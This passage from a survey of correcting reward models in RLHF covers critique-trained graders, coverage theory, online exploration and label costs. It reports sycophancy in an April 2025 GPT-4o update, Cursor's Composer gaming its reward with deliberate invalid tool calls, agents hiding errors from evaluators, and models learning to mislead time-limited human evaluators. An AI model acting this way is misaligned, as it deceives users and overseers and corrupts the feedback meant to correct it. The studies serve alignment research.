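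Each update did correct the score-only grader, and its agreement with the expert rose sharply on the current stories. The agreement then collapsed as the policy moved on. A score of 62 could reflect a weak ending, stale images or a muddled plot, and a grader that sees only the number can mistake some other feature of low-scoring stories, such as sentence length, for the cause. A critique that names the weak ending leaves less room for this mistake. (Ye and Benton show the difference in robustness but don't test this explanation.)

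The critique-trained grader also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score immediately. Written reasoning might make a grader harder to fool even if it never sees an expert's critique. A grader that reasoned in writing but learned only from scores would have separated the effect of the critiques from that of the written reasoning.

The expert's scores turned out to be unnecessary. In another version, the grader saw a story together with the expert's critique and wrote its own assessment. The system discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. With the ultra-light number of stories, this closed about 80% of the gap, whether or not the critique came with the expert's score. This is convenient because people may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to choose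 between scores of 61 and 64.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, with critiques written by people. Its grader reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Of the 60,000 pairs labelled with the preferred answer, 12,000 also had a human critique. One version of the grader was rewarded only for picking the preferred answer. With just two options, such a grader can often be right for bad reasons, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

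The full version also checked each critique against a list of points that a good critique should make. A second model learned to write these lists from the human critiques, and then wrote them for pairs that had none. The grader earned extra reward for a correct choice in proportion to

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points it covered correctly, u the number it missed and e the number it got wrong. If a critique covers three points, misses two and misstates one, this comes to 6/10.

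Both versions of the grader reasoned in writing and trained on the same pairs. At 12 billion parameters, the version that learned from critiques averaged 70.3 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for the other. Li and colleagues also used each grader to train a small language model for 100 steps. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with the critique-trained grader and fell to 83.7 with the other. Results improved steadily as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000.

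This supports the value of written reasons, but not of collecting them during training on the model's own answers, because people wrote all the critiques beforehand about other models' answers. Fine-tuning graders to imitate the human critiques directly was also unreliable. It raised the 12-billion-parameter grader's average from 63.1 to 65.2 but lowered a 4-billion-parameter grader's from 62.9 to 61.4.

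### Predicting whether a grader will help

It would save a lot of computing to know how useful a grader is before training a policy on it. Ye and Benton use the advantage correlation, which measures how well the grader and the expert agree about which answers to the same prompt are better:

ρ = average over prompts of [ mean(A_exp · A_pr) / (sd(A_exp) · sd(A_pr)) ]

A_exp and A_pr are an answer's advantages under the expert's and the grader's scores, and sd is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of advantages are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It is unaffected by a tendency to score all stories high, or all stories on certain topics, because neither changes which answers training favours.

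The reasoning behind it starts from a small training step, which changes the probability of each answer roughly in proportion to its advantage under the grader:

Δπ(y given x) ≈ η · π(y given x) · A_pr(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and η the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding them up gives the change in the expert's average score:

ΔJ ≈ η · mean(R_exp · A_pr)

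Since A_pr averages zero for each prompt, replacing R_exp with A_exp gives the same result. If A_pr and A_exp are positively correlated, the expert's score should rise.

In an invented example, an expert scores four stories on one topic 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the grader scores them 70, 72, 80 and 78. The correlation is 0.87, even though the grader's scores average 20 points higher. During training, the policy starts writing a kind of story that the grader scores at 95 and the expert at 20. Adding one such story to the group lowers the correlation to −0.53. Measuring the correlation before training would not have revealed this problem, because the policy didn't yet write such stories.

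In the experiments, the correlation was useful for choosing between graders made in similar ways. Rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. The correlation was a poor guide for comparing graders made by different methods, as the prompts with five example assessments showed. The expert's score also sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. The predicted change was nearly always an increase, even when the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is partly because scores rise gradually but can collapse suddenly when outputs become incoherent or far too long.

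Measuring the correlation precisely takes about 1,000 expert samples. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used only 100 expert-labelled pairs to validate its automated judge before training. That may be enough to reject a bad judge, but probably not to choose between two similar ones.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with frozen judges of school mathematics. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge. A blind test of several such predictors on three new judges, however, was inconclusive. Measuring agreement before training is a sensible way to rule out poor graders, but neither set of experiments justifies skipping the checks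 during training.

### When the expert is a person

Ye and Benton studied two tasks and ran each method only once or twice. Results varied noticeably between runs that used the same data but different random seeds, so the large difference between prompts and fine-tuning is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication.

The same expert model, Opus 4.1, wrote the critiques, defined the maximum and graded the final results. A policy that learned to satisfy that model's particular preferences would therefore count as a success, whether or not readers liked its stories. This is a concern because, in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), language-model judges preferred model-written sections of academic papers to human experts' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Rubrics tuned on human-written sections reversed the preference. Full recovery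 of the gap is good evidence that a weak grader can learn a stronger model's judgment, but much weaker evidence that it would learn a person's.

Collecting this much feedback from people would also take a long time. If a person took ten minutes to read a story and write a critique, the ultra-light budget of 7,500 samples would take 1,250 hours, and the heavy budget of 50,000 would take more than 8,000. The prompt method needs very few full critiques, and a person could do its checks by giving scores alone, but it recovered only about a third of the gap. People would also tire, disagree with one another and write less than Opus does.

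The experiments also assume that the expert is better at the task than the policy. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tested the opposite case, in which a weaker model criticises a stronger one's work. The weaker model's critiques could still improve the stronger model's answers on tests of reasoning and instruction following, but the gains depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, and the training method first filtered out poor ones.

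## How many labels a correction needs: theory and exploration experiments

The experiments described so far used between 50 labels, for a simulated backflip, and 1.4 million, for Llama 2-Chat. Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks, but the number of labels needed also depends on coverage, which is how well the labelled data represents the behaviour whose reward the agent needs to know. For a simple kind of reward, a short calculation shows how strong this effect is.

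### Only some pairs count

Suppose the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features someone has already chosen:

r(A) = θ₁φ₁(A) + θ₂φ₂(A) + … + θ_d φ_d(A)

In Pong, φ₁(A) could be the number of points scored in clip A and φ₂(A) the number conceded. The d weights are unknown and have to be inferred from the labels. A pair in which neither clip shows a scored point provides no information about θ₁.

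Now take m pairs whose clips differ by one scored point and in no other feature. If the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard error of the estimate of θ₁ is about

1 / √( m P (1 − P) )

where P is the probability that the person prefers the clip with the point. If the true weight is 1, P is 0.73, and 100 such pairs give a standard error of about 0.23. Four times as many pairs would halve it.

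In the invented Pong game, about 0.2% of the pairs from random play differed in scoring. At that rate, it takes 50,000 labels to collect 100 useful ones. If online sampling raises the share to 50%, it takes 200, so the same precision requires 250 times fewer labels.

The figure of 250 rests on several assumptions:

- The share of useful pairs jumps to 50% at once. If it climbs steadily from 0.2% to 50% during training, it averages about 25% and the saving is about 125-fold. If the agent never discovers scoring, there is no saving.
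- The system pairs clips at random. If a share p of clips shows a point, then 2p(1 − p) of random pairs differ in scoring, which is never more than 50%. A system that always set a clip with a point against one without could double the saving.
- Scoring varies separately from the other features. If the paddle is at the top of the screen in every clip that shows a point, no number of these labels will tell the two apart.
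- Late labels are as reliable as early ones. Anthropic's reward model predicted people's choices less well on answers from later policies, so this is doubtful for chat assistants.
- The features are known. Nobody has such a list for a helpful answer, and a neural network may generalise from other comparisons or fail to.

### Pessimism about what the labels don't cover

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this argument. Write z for the feature differences of one pair, and let Σ be the average of z zᵀ over all n labelled pairs. Σ is a table of how much the pairs vary in each direction, and in the Pong example its entry for scoring is 0.002, compared with 4/9 for conceding. With probability at least 1 − δ, the usual fit θ̂ satisfies

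√( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

An error in a direction where the pairs hardly vary adds almost nothing to the left-hand side, so the error there can be large without violating the bound.

The bound is not useful for setting a label budget. C includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people's choices between very unequal clips are nearly certain and so carry little information. If rewards can be as large as 5, that factor is about 150. The bound does show how the number of labels needed changes with coverage.

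Zhu and colleagues then ask how to choose a policy when the labels are fixed. Their pessimistic method subtracts a charge for poor coverage from each policy's estimated reward. In simplified form, it maximises

θ̂ · φ(π) − f √( φ(π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(π) )

Here φ(π) is the average of the features under policy π, and f is the right-hand side of the bound above. With π\* as the best policy, the chosen policy falls short of it by at most a constant times

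√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) · √( φ(π\*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(π\*) )

The second factor involves only the best policy, so the data can cover bad policies poorly without weakening the guarantee. In the worst case, no other offline method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which maximising the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many labels there are. The pessimistic method's loss on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

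That is a good argument for caution in offline training, and the paper treats the KL penalty as a practical way to apply it. But the best policy in Pong scores points, and only 0.2% of the pairs vary in scoring. The direction for scoring therefore contributes 1/√0.002, or about 22, to the second factor, compared with 1.4 if half the pairs varied in it. Like the cautious ensemble rules, pessimism would discourage the agent from trying to score. A system that can request new comparisons should seek out uncertainty instead, and the paper suggests comparing the pairs whose feature differences the past data cover worst.

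### Fresh answers scored by an old reward model

A different coverage result concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared it with RLHF when both have the same offline labels. They measure coverage by the ratio

π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)

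where π_ref is the reference policy that wrote the labelled answers. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant for every possible policy π, and local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference policy produces only the first two. DPO can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still set both probabilities slightly too low. If each is 10% below its ideal value, the missing 10% goes to the third answer, which has no labels. RLHF avoids this because it samples answers from the current policy and penalizes any that the reference policy would not give.

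Global coverage is impractical for text because the constant would have to be at least as large as the number of possible answers. Local coverage is a milder condition, but the guarantee it gives can also be weak. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R and the KL penalty has coefficient β, the proof limits the policy's divergence to 2R/β. With R = 5, this limit is 200 nats for β = 0.05 and 10,000 nats for Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001, which is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing.

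The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a reward model with bounded scores that is accurate on average over the reference policy's answers, but it doesn't require a linear reward. "Online" in the paper's title refers to sampling new answers and scoring them with the existing reward model. Song and colleagues leave collecting new labels to future work. In their experiment with Reddit summaries, they added to DPO a KL penalty computed on newly sampled answers and used no new labels. The win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Some of the benefit that people attribute to online training therefore requires no new labels.

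### What the learner loses while it asks

When labels arrive during training, theorists usually count regret, the total reward lost along the way. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study an agent that runs two policies in each round and asks a person which run was better. Its regret after T rounds is

Σ [ s(π\*) − ½ s(π_t) − ½ s(π′_t) ]

where s is a policy's expected true score, and π_t and π′_t are the two policies from round t. If the agent knows how its environment behaves, then, apart from logarithms, regret grows at most in proportion to

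S H d √T

with S the number of possible situations, H the length of a run and d the number of features. The version for an unknown environment has more terms but also grows with √T. The average loss per round then falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The bound for reward repair has the same form.

Unlike the offline bounds, this bound has no factor for how well a dataset covers the best policy, because the agent chooses what to try. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the score is linear in known features of the whole run and that the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The features don't have to be sums over steps, so one could be whether a robot ever broke anything.

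Algorithms of this kind search for the policies whose comparison would be most informative, which nobody can do efficiently in reinforcement learning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with random sampling. Its algorithm samples a reward from those that fit the labels so far, trains a policy on it with any standard method, and compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous one. When the labels leave the reward uncertain, the samples vary widely, so the agent tries different behaviors. Regret still grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

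### Adding online labels to an old dataset

Most developers already have some offline comparisons and want to know how many online ones to add. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. In each round, a person compares new answers from the policy, and the system trains the policy on these comparisons and a random sample of the old ones, using a DPO-style loss that also encourages unfamiliar answers.

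For linear rewards and T online labels, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most about

K √( d · d_hyb / T )

where K depends only on the size of the rewards and d_hyb is the number of directions that the old data cover poorly, with a variance below roughly 1/T. Without the old data, d_hyb would equal d. If the old pairs cover 90 of 100 directions well, the same bound takes a tenth of the online labels. In Pong with 200 online labels, the threshold is about 0.005. Conceding is far above it and scoring is below it, so the online labels only have to settle the value of scoring.

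Bose and colleagues say that this beats the best possible result for purely offline or purely online training. That is true of how the bounds grow with d. But K grows exponentially with the largest total reward, and the lower bounds leave this factor out, so at realistic sizes the comparison could favour either side. The labeller again follows the Bradley–Terry model. Their experiment is also synthetic, with 500 possible responses and a linear reward with 100 weights. With the same total number of pairs, combining 500 offline pairs with online ones beat every purely offline or purely online method they tried.

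*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that old comparisons improve later online learning, and that the improvement is much larger when the algorithm is given the earlier rater's level of competence.

More labels can't make up for experience the agent doesn't have. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses an agent that learns from a fixed set of past behaviour and can request reward labels only for that behaviour. The paper splits the gap between the learned policy and the best policy into a part due to the fixed data, which labels can't reduce, and a part that they can. The ideal labels for reducing the second part cover situations the best policy would visit, which supports asking about good behaviour as well as behaviour the agent is uncertain about.

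### Exploration with language models

Applying these ideas to a language model requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses an epistemic neural network, here a reward model with an extra input z. Each value of z gives a slightly different reward function, so a single network can serve as an ensemble.

Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the system picked two for comparison. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons simulated the labeller. The team compared four rules:

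- Passive sampling takes two answers at random, as most RLHF systems do.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted winner varies most with z.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one z and takes the best answer under it, then draws another z for the second answer.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer queries than the other methods to reach high win rates against Gemini Nano. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax can waste labels on refining the scores of answers already known to be poor, whereas Thompson sampling compares answers that each have some chance of being the best. They did not train the language model, which only generated 100 answers from which the reward model chose one. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen pairs improve a reward model, but it did not test whether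 they can correct one while the policy is changing.

Most of the same team ran a larger experiment in which they also trained the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the labels.

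| Method | Answers compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | Once, after the last label |
| Periodic | Two from the latest round's policy | From scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two of 16 from the current policy, at random | Small adjustments every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most uncertain pair of 16 from the current policy | Small adjustments every 64 labels |

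All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This is the clearest measurement so far of the labels saved at equal quality, but fresh answers, carefully chosen pairs and a new training rule all contributed to the tenfold saving.

Frequent labels did not keep training stable, so the training rule mattered too. Earlier versions of the online method improved for a while and then collapsed, even though the reward model received fresh labels after every 64 comparisons. The policy's training signal for an answer was P − ½, where P is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number ε to every signal. A lower learning rate or a return to an earlier checkpoint also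 helped, but reduced the win rate somewhat.

They project that the gain will reach 1,000-fold, with a million online labels matching a billion offline ones. The projection fits each method's win rate with

w(n) = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. For the offline method, this extends the curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data tested. A small error in b would change the answer enormously, so the 1,000-fold figure is a conjecture and the tenfold one a measurement.

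Even the measurement used a simulated labeller that never tires and whose choices follow exactly the formula the reward model assumes. The same simulator also judged the final answers, which is a weakness of Ye and Benton's experiments too. No experiment has yet confirmed the saving with human labels.

### Smaller savings, and methods without a reward model

According to Asghari and colleagues, the gains reported for other methods are two- to fivefold, on a much narrower range of prompts. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, matched DPO with about half as many preference queries. Their theory bounds the total number of queries at about d²/Δ², regardless of how long learning continues, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best answer and the alternatives. Halving the gap quadruples this bound, so it could be very large for open-ended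 writing, where many answers are nearly as good as the best.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) also builds on DPO. It adds this term to the loss that training minimises:

α Σ log π(ỹ)

The answers ỹ come from a separate sampling policy, such as the reference policy. Lowering their probability leaves more probability for unfamiliar answers, and α sets the strength of this effect. The method's theoretical shortfall shrinks as 1/√T. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes most exploration methods for language models as variations on adding a bonus to a DPO-style loss. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model and couldn't make it competitive with their online method, though another team might have tuned it better.

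The right pair of answers to show also depends on who is labelling. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) draws both answers by Thompson sampling when the labellers are users of a live system, who should receive good answers while it learns. For paid crowdworkers, it draws the first answer the same way but picks the second to make the comparison as uncertain as possible, since a crowdworker loses nothing by reading a bad answer.

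### Costs that a label count leaves out

Exploration replaces some human work with computing. For every label, the information-directed method had the model write 32 answers, 16 to choose the pair from and 16 more to train the policy on, while the offline method had it write four. Because the information-directed method used a tenth as many labels, it needed 640,000 answers in total compared with 800,000, so in this case saving labels didn't require more sampling. *AERO* (2026), which uses disagreement within an ensemble to select pairs for the labeller, plots win rates against the number of queries and reports computing use separately, which is a sensible practice for the whole field.

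The label counts also exclude some judgments. The offline method saved a copy of its policy every 160 batches and kept the one with the best simulated win rate on 1,000 test prompts. At 200,000 labels, this means about 20 copies and 20,000 further judgments, as many as the exploring method's entire training budget. A simulator provides these judgments for free, but a company would have to pay people for them.

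Retraining from scratch takes more compute as rounds get shorter. If each of k equal rounds makes one pass over all the labels so far, the total work is (k + 1)/2 times that of a single pass at the end. With 8 rounds, this is 4.5 times as much. With a round for every 64 labels and a total of 200,000 labels, it is more than 1,500 times as much. Making small adjustments to the existing models avoids this extra work, but retraining from scratch worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

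Waiting for people may be a bigger burden than either. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. If labellers sit ready and each round takes ten minutes, the waiting totals 52 hours. If each batch goes to an outside firm and comes back the next working day, the rounds take more than a year. Labellers also wait while the system chooses queries, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a slow selection method may be impractical when a person is sitting at the screen.

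### Why larger batches go stale

Batching reduces the delay because many people can label at once. Ten batches of 2,000 would cut the year to two working weeks. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use batches for this reason, whereas most earlier theory assumes that a person answers in every round.

The drawback is that a batch reflects what the policy did when the system assembled it. As an invented example, suppose 0.2% of pairs are useful at first, and each update raises that share tenfold, up to a maximum of 50%. A single batch of 5,000 labels contains 10 useful pairs, five batches of 1,000 contain about 1,220, and fifty batches of 100 contain about 2,370. The number of useful pairs grows more than a hundredfold from one batch to five, but less than doubles from five to fifty.

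The last figure is also too optimistic. The first batch of 100 would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing a useful pair, and without one the update has no information about scoring. Very small batches make sense only once the useful behaviour is fairly common.

If the policy keeps training while people label, as in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari runs, the labels are out of date when they arrive. Pausing training until they arrive keeps them current but leaves expensive hardware idle. A compromise is to keep training for a limited number of steps, which requires some idea of how far the reward model can be trusted.

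Large batches can also be repetitive. A rule that picks the most uncertain pairs may choose 2,000 versions of the same question, because nobody labels any of them until the batch is complete. A system can avoid this by using the coverage table Σ, which depends on which pairs people compare and not on their answers. The system can therefore add each chosen pair to the table before anyone labels it, then look for a pair that covers something else. This works only approximately with neural networks, because their features change during training.

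### The price of one answer

A label count ignores how long each answer takes. At one minute each, 20,000 comparisons take 333 hours and 200,000 take 3,333 hours. If the 20,000 selected pairs took ten minutes each, the tenfold saving would vanish. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the most informative queries can be hard for people to answer, although rules based on information gain tend to produce easier queries than some alternatives. The examples from Asghari and colleagues include both easy and hard queries. In one, a person would have had to decide whether a comment was positive or neutral. In another, they would have had to read two detailed explanations of a 1933 order on gold and decide which was better reasoned.

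The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that give each annotator a separate value of β, the reliability setting of *B-Pref*'s simulated teachers, and a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues that selects the conversation and the annotator together. For two answers of nearly equal quality, the information in a label grows with β², so one label from an expert with a β of 2 provides as much information as one label from each of four annotators with a β of 1. If the expert costs ten times as much per label, the four annotators provide that information for less money. This comparison holds only if all five people want the same thing and differ just in how often they make mistakes.

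## When the new feedback is itself misleading

The label counts so far are based on the assumption that people's answers follow the true reward, apart from random mistakes, which average out over enough labels. When most people make the same mistake, extra labels give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. The best-known case is probably an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

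### A chatbot that agreed too much

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

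OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning on several separately weighted reward signals. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

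OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on user ratings, the frank answer wins by 0.58 to 0.50. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.56. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would only confirm that users like the flattering answer.

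OpenAI blames user ratings only in part. Its early assessment is that they can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company published neither the weights nor a comparison with a version trained without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

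In its first and blunter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This diagnosis is more specific than "users like flattery". A user who gets enthusiastic support for a rash decision can press thumbs-up immediately, but any harm comes later, when nobody is rating the answer.

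### Tests with the same blind spot

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new version. But much the same kind of judgment had helped to train it, so a fault that users rewarded in training would also look good in the test.

OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

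The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The sycophancy tests are a more convincing remedy than the focus on long-term satisfaction, because they measure the fault directly and don't depend on users objecting to it. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick rating, but it takes longer to measure and is harder to trace to a particular answer. Both accounts appeared within days of the rollback, so they contain no evidence that the remedies worked.

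### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, a code editor, retrains on its users' responses far more often. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the user can accept or reject. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a system that turns these responses straight into rewards, without a reward model. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

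0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

The training method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, far more than any paid labelling project could handle.

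The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed far fewer, which helps anyone distracted by bad suggestions. However, the reward was based on acceptance, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

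Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for the user. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it for regressions on a set of benchmarks. In tests against the earlier version, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the user has had some time to run the code.

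Composer also learned to game the reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds one time in ten. Trying the task then earns −0.8 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. More user responses could not have corrected this, because the system was discarding the examples that showed the problem. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

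Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Asking is often the right choice, so no single question looked like a fault. Cursor noticed only because it was monitoring how often the model made edits, and then changed the reward formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to hide, because they have work to do and notice when the model fails them. Each attempt then shows developers a problem to fix. This argument is persuasive for code that doesn't run, but much less so for faults that users cannot see, or that they enjoy, as with GPT-4o. Three lines of research explain why even many new labels may leave such faults in place.

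### Judging a run from its log

People often see only part of what an agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an evaluator who sees some observations o of a run, forms a belief about what happened, and compares runs by their expected total reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF ignores this step and, with unlimited labels, learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ given o) G(s′)

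Here s is the real run, and the sum covers every run s′ that the evaluator considers possible. B is the probability the evaluator gives to s′, and G is the true total reward of s′. The agent therefore maximises how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −3, a hidden failure −5, and skipping the installation 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and a success always shows in the log. When the log is blank, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, and so values a blank log at −1.

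| Behaviour | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

The agent learns to hide errors, and would stop only if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 60%. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better than the truly best policy because it makes people overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to stop people underestimating it, for example by filling the log with details that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults.

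The remedy they study is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the formula that links labels to rewards. They tested it in four small cases with a simulated evaluator. The system was given the evaluator's exact choice probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four cases, while the version that modelled beliefs chose the best policy in three, though the paper attributes one of those three to luck.

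Luck comes into it because labels can leave the reward ambiguous even when the system knows the beliefs perfectly. In the invented example, the labels show only that

0.8 × (value of skipping) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = −1

The true values, 0 and −5, satisfy this equation, but so do −2 and 3, which would make hiding failures attractive. No number of comparisons between logs can show which pair is right, but inspecting the machine once could. Lang and colleagues therefore also suggest mixing easy judgments of logs with more laborious judgments of everything that happened.

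They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward, provided there is no such ambiguity. In practice, nobody has a table of what a labeller believes about a long computer session. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores the same remedy, but the evidence for it so far is a proof of concept.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

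An evaluator who has access to everything may still lack the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how ordinary RLHF affects people's judgment when time is short. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

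For the questions, the team trained policies on two reward models. One was trained on judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the team used a stand-in for human checking and rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
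|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators weren't simply facing harder problems. They also worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on the programs.

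After training, the question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs written by the coding models became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's tests.

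Wen and colleagues kept the reward fixed and collected no new labels during training, so their experiment does not measure the effect of online feedback, but it does show how these evaluators would have labelled new outputs. In the usual kind of overoptimisation, a person sees the bad output and marks it down, whereas these evaluators would have accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers to questions. A reward model updated on their labels would have learned to score those answers highly.

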